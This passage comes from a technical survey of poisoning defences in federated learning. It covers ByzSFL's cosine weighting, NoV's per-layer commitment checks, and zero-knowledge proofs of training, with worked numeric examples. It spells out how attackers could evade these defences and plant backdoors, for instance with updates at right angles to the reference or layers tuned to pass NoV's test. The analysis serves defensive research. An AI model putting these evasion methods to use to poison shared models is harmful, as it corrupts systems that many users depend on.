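The method also takes a lot of computing. For 20 clients and a ResNet-18 model, the accuracy check took 7 minutes on a simulated local network and 58 minutes on a simulated long-distance one. Much of this work could run in parallel on larger machines.

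### ByzSFL: a provable weight for each client

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, give more weight to updates that point in the same direction as a reference update. They take this rule from an earlier method, FLTrust. A server computes the reference g by training on a small data set of its own. A client with the update u gets the weight

w = max(0, cos(u, g)),

where cos is the cosine similarity. The client also rescales its update to the length of g, so it contributes w × (|g| / |u|) × u. For the reference (3, 4), which has length 5, this gives:

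| Client's update | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | (3.84, 2.88) |
| (300, 400) | 1 | (3, 4) |
| (8, −6) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (−3, −4) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (7, 1) | 0.71 | (3.5, 0.5) |

The client computes the weight itself, applies it to its update and encrypts the result. It then proves that it did each step correctly, without revealing the update or the weight. One server can add up the encrypted contributions, but only a second server can decrypt the total. The second server learns only the sum of the contributions and the sum of the weights, and divides the first sum by the second. Privacy fails if the two servers collude.

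Under this rule, an attacker gains nothing by enlarging an update, as (300, 400) shows. Fan and colleagues argue that arbitrary updates would also have little influence because their similarity to the reference would be very low. But clients need the reference to compute their weights, so an attacker can design an update around it. The update (7, 1) is the reference plus a push of (4, −3) at right angles to it. Half of that push, (2, −1.5), ends up in the contribution. An attacker can't move the contribution any further at right angles to the reference, but it can repeat the push in every round.

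An honest client loses all its influence if its update is at right angles to the reference or points against it. The update (8, −6), for example, could come from a hospital whose patients differ from those in the server's data set. The server's data therefore determine which honest clients can influence the model.

Fan and colleagues measured time and bandwidth but didn't test any poisoning attacks. *No Vandalism* tested the underlying rule, FLTrust, and found that it stopped a backdoor on EMNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, FLTrust missed the attackers and removed some honest clients instead, so the backdoor worked better than with no defence.

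With 304,000 parameters, a ByzSFL client spent 76 seconds on encryption and 8 seconds on its proof, and sent 128 MB. The proof was only 803 bytes. Eight seconds seems too short for a proof covering the encryption of 304,000 entries, so the measured proof may cover less than the full statement.

### NoV: checking each layer

*No Vandalism* presents NoV, which applies its filter to Pedersen commitments. Each client commits to every entry of its update and proves that the length of the whole update is within a limit. It also proves a property of the direction of each layer's update, because a backdoor often changes only a few layers and a test of the whole vector can miss this.

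For each layer, the client proves that the inner product of its update and the current model's parameters is not negative. The parameters are public, so the server can compute a commitment to the inner product from the commitments to the update's entries. In the toy group, 12 is a commitment to 3 with blinding 5, and 6 is a commitment to 4 with blinding 2. If the layer's parameters are 2 and −1, the inner product is 3 × 2 − 4 = 2. The server computes 12² / 6 = 6/6 = 1, which is a commitment to 2 with blinding 8, since 2² × 3^8 = 4 × 6 = 24, or 1 modulo 23. The client then gives a range proof for this commitment.

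The server ranks clients by how many of their layers pass and keeps the highest-ranked. The same commitments later protect the aggregation, so a client can't pass the filter with one update and contribute another. The server learns how many of each client's layers passed, which is more than it learns from a simple limit on length. It also tells every client which clients' updates it kept.

In the experiments, 3 of the 30 clients were malicious and tried to plant backdoors for rare inputs. They knew the limit on update length and kept their updates within it, so the limit alone removed none of those updates. NoV kept the backdoor's success rate low without hurting the model's other answers, and it worked when up to 20 percent of clients were malicious.

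It achieved this by discarding at least half of the clients. On CIFAR-10 it kept 12 out of 30, so it dropped at least 15 of the 27 honest ones. On EMNIST it kept half and dropped at least 12 honest clients. The direction test is also only a rough guide to honesty. To pass, a layer needs a non-negative inner product, which means that the update doesn't shrink the layer's parameters overall, but honest training sometimes needs to shrink them.

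An attacker who knows the test could adjust its update layer by layer until every layer passes. The attacker would then rank at the top, ahead of honest clients who hadn't adjusted their updates to pass. The attackers in the experiments adjusted only the length of their updates, so the results don't show how well NoV would withstand this attack.

NoV's proofs are slow as well. For 272,000 parameters, a round took 1,335 seconds of computing and 557 MB of traffic.

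### Proving the training itself

A client could instead prove that its update came from real training. It would commit to its data set, then prove that the prescribed training steps, run on that data, turn the current model into the one it submits. Random choices, such as the order of the examples, would have to come from a hash of the commitment so that the client can't pick them.

A zero-knowledge proof that a client trained correctly would reveal nothing about its data. It also wouldn't penalise an honest client for having unusual data, because it wouldn't compare clients with each other. It would prevent model poisoning but not data poisoning, since a client can train correctly on mislabelled data, such as images of 7s labelled as 1s.

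Results from Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that restricting malicious clients to data poisoning would still help. In handwriting recognition, data poisoning lowered accuracy by 2 points, while model poisoning by a tenth as many clients lowered it by 10. They also found that limiting the size of each client's data set was highly effective against data poisoning. A server can't verify that a client obeys this limit if the client merely reports how many examples it has, but a proof of training could enforce it.

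The obstacle to proving that a client trained correctly is the amount of computing. In a simple network, each training example takes roughly three multiplications per parameter. A client that trains on 100 examples five times, as in the tests by Sun and colleagues, needs about 1,500 multiplications per parameter, while a proof of the update's length needs about one. If the time grew in proportion, the 5.5 seconds that ACORN's length proof added for a small digit classifier would become more than two hours. Specialised proofs for matrix multiplication can reduce this time. Fan and colleagues point out that the client also has to round at every step, because training uses fractions and these proofs work with whole numbers.

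Ruling out false data as well would require someone to vouch for each training example. A hospital's laboratory could sign its test results, and the client could prove that it trained only on signed ones. Nobody can vouch in the same way for what a person types on a phone, because an attacker can type whatever they want the model to learn.
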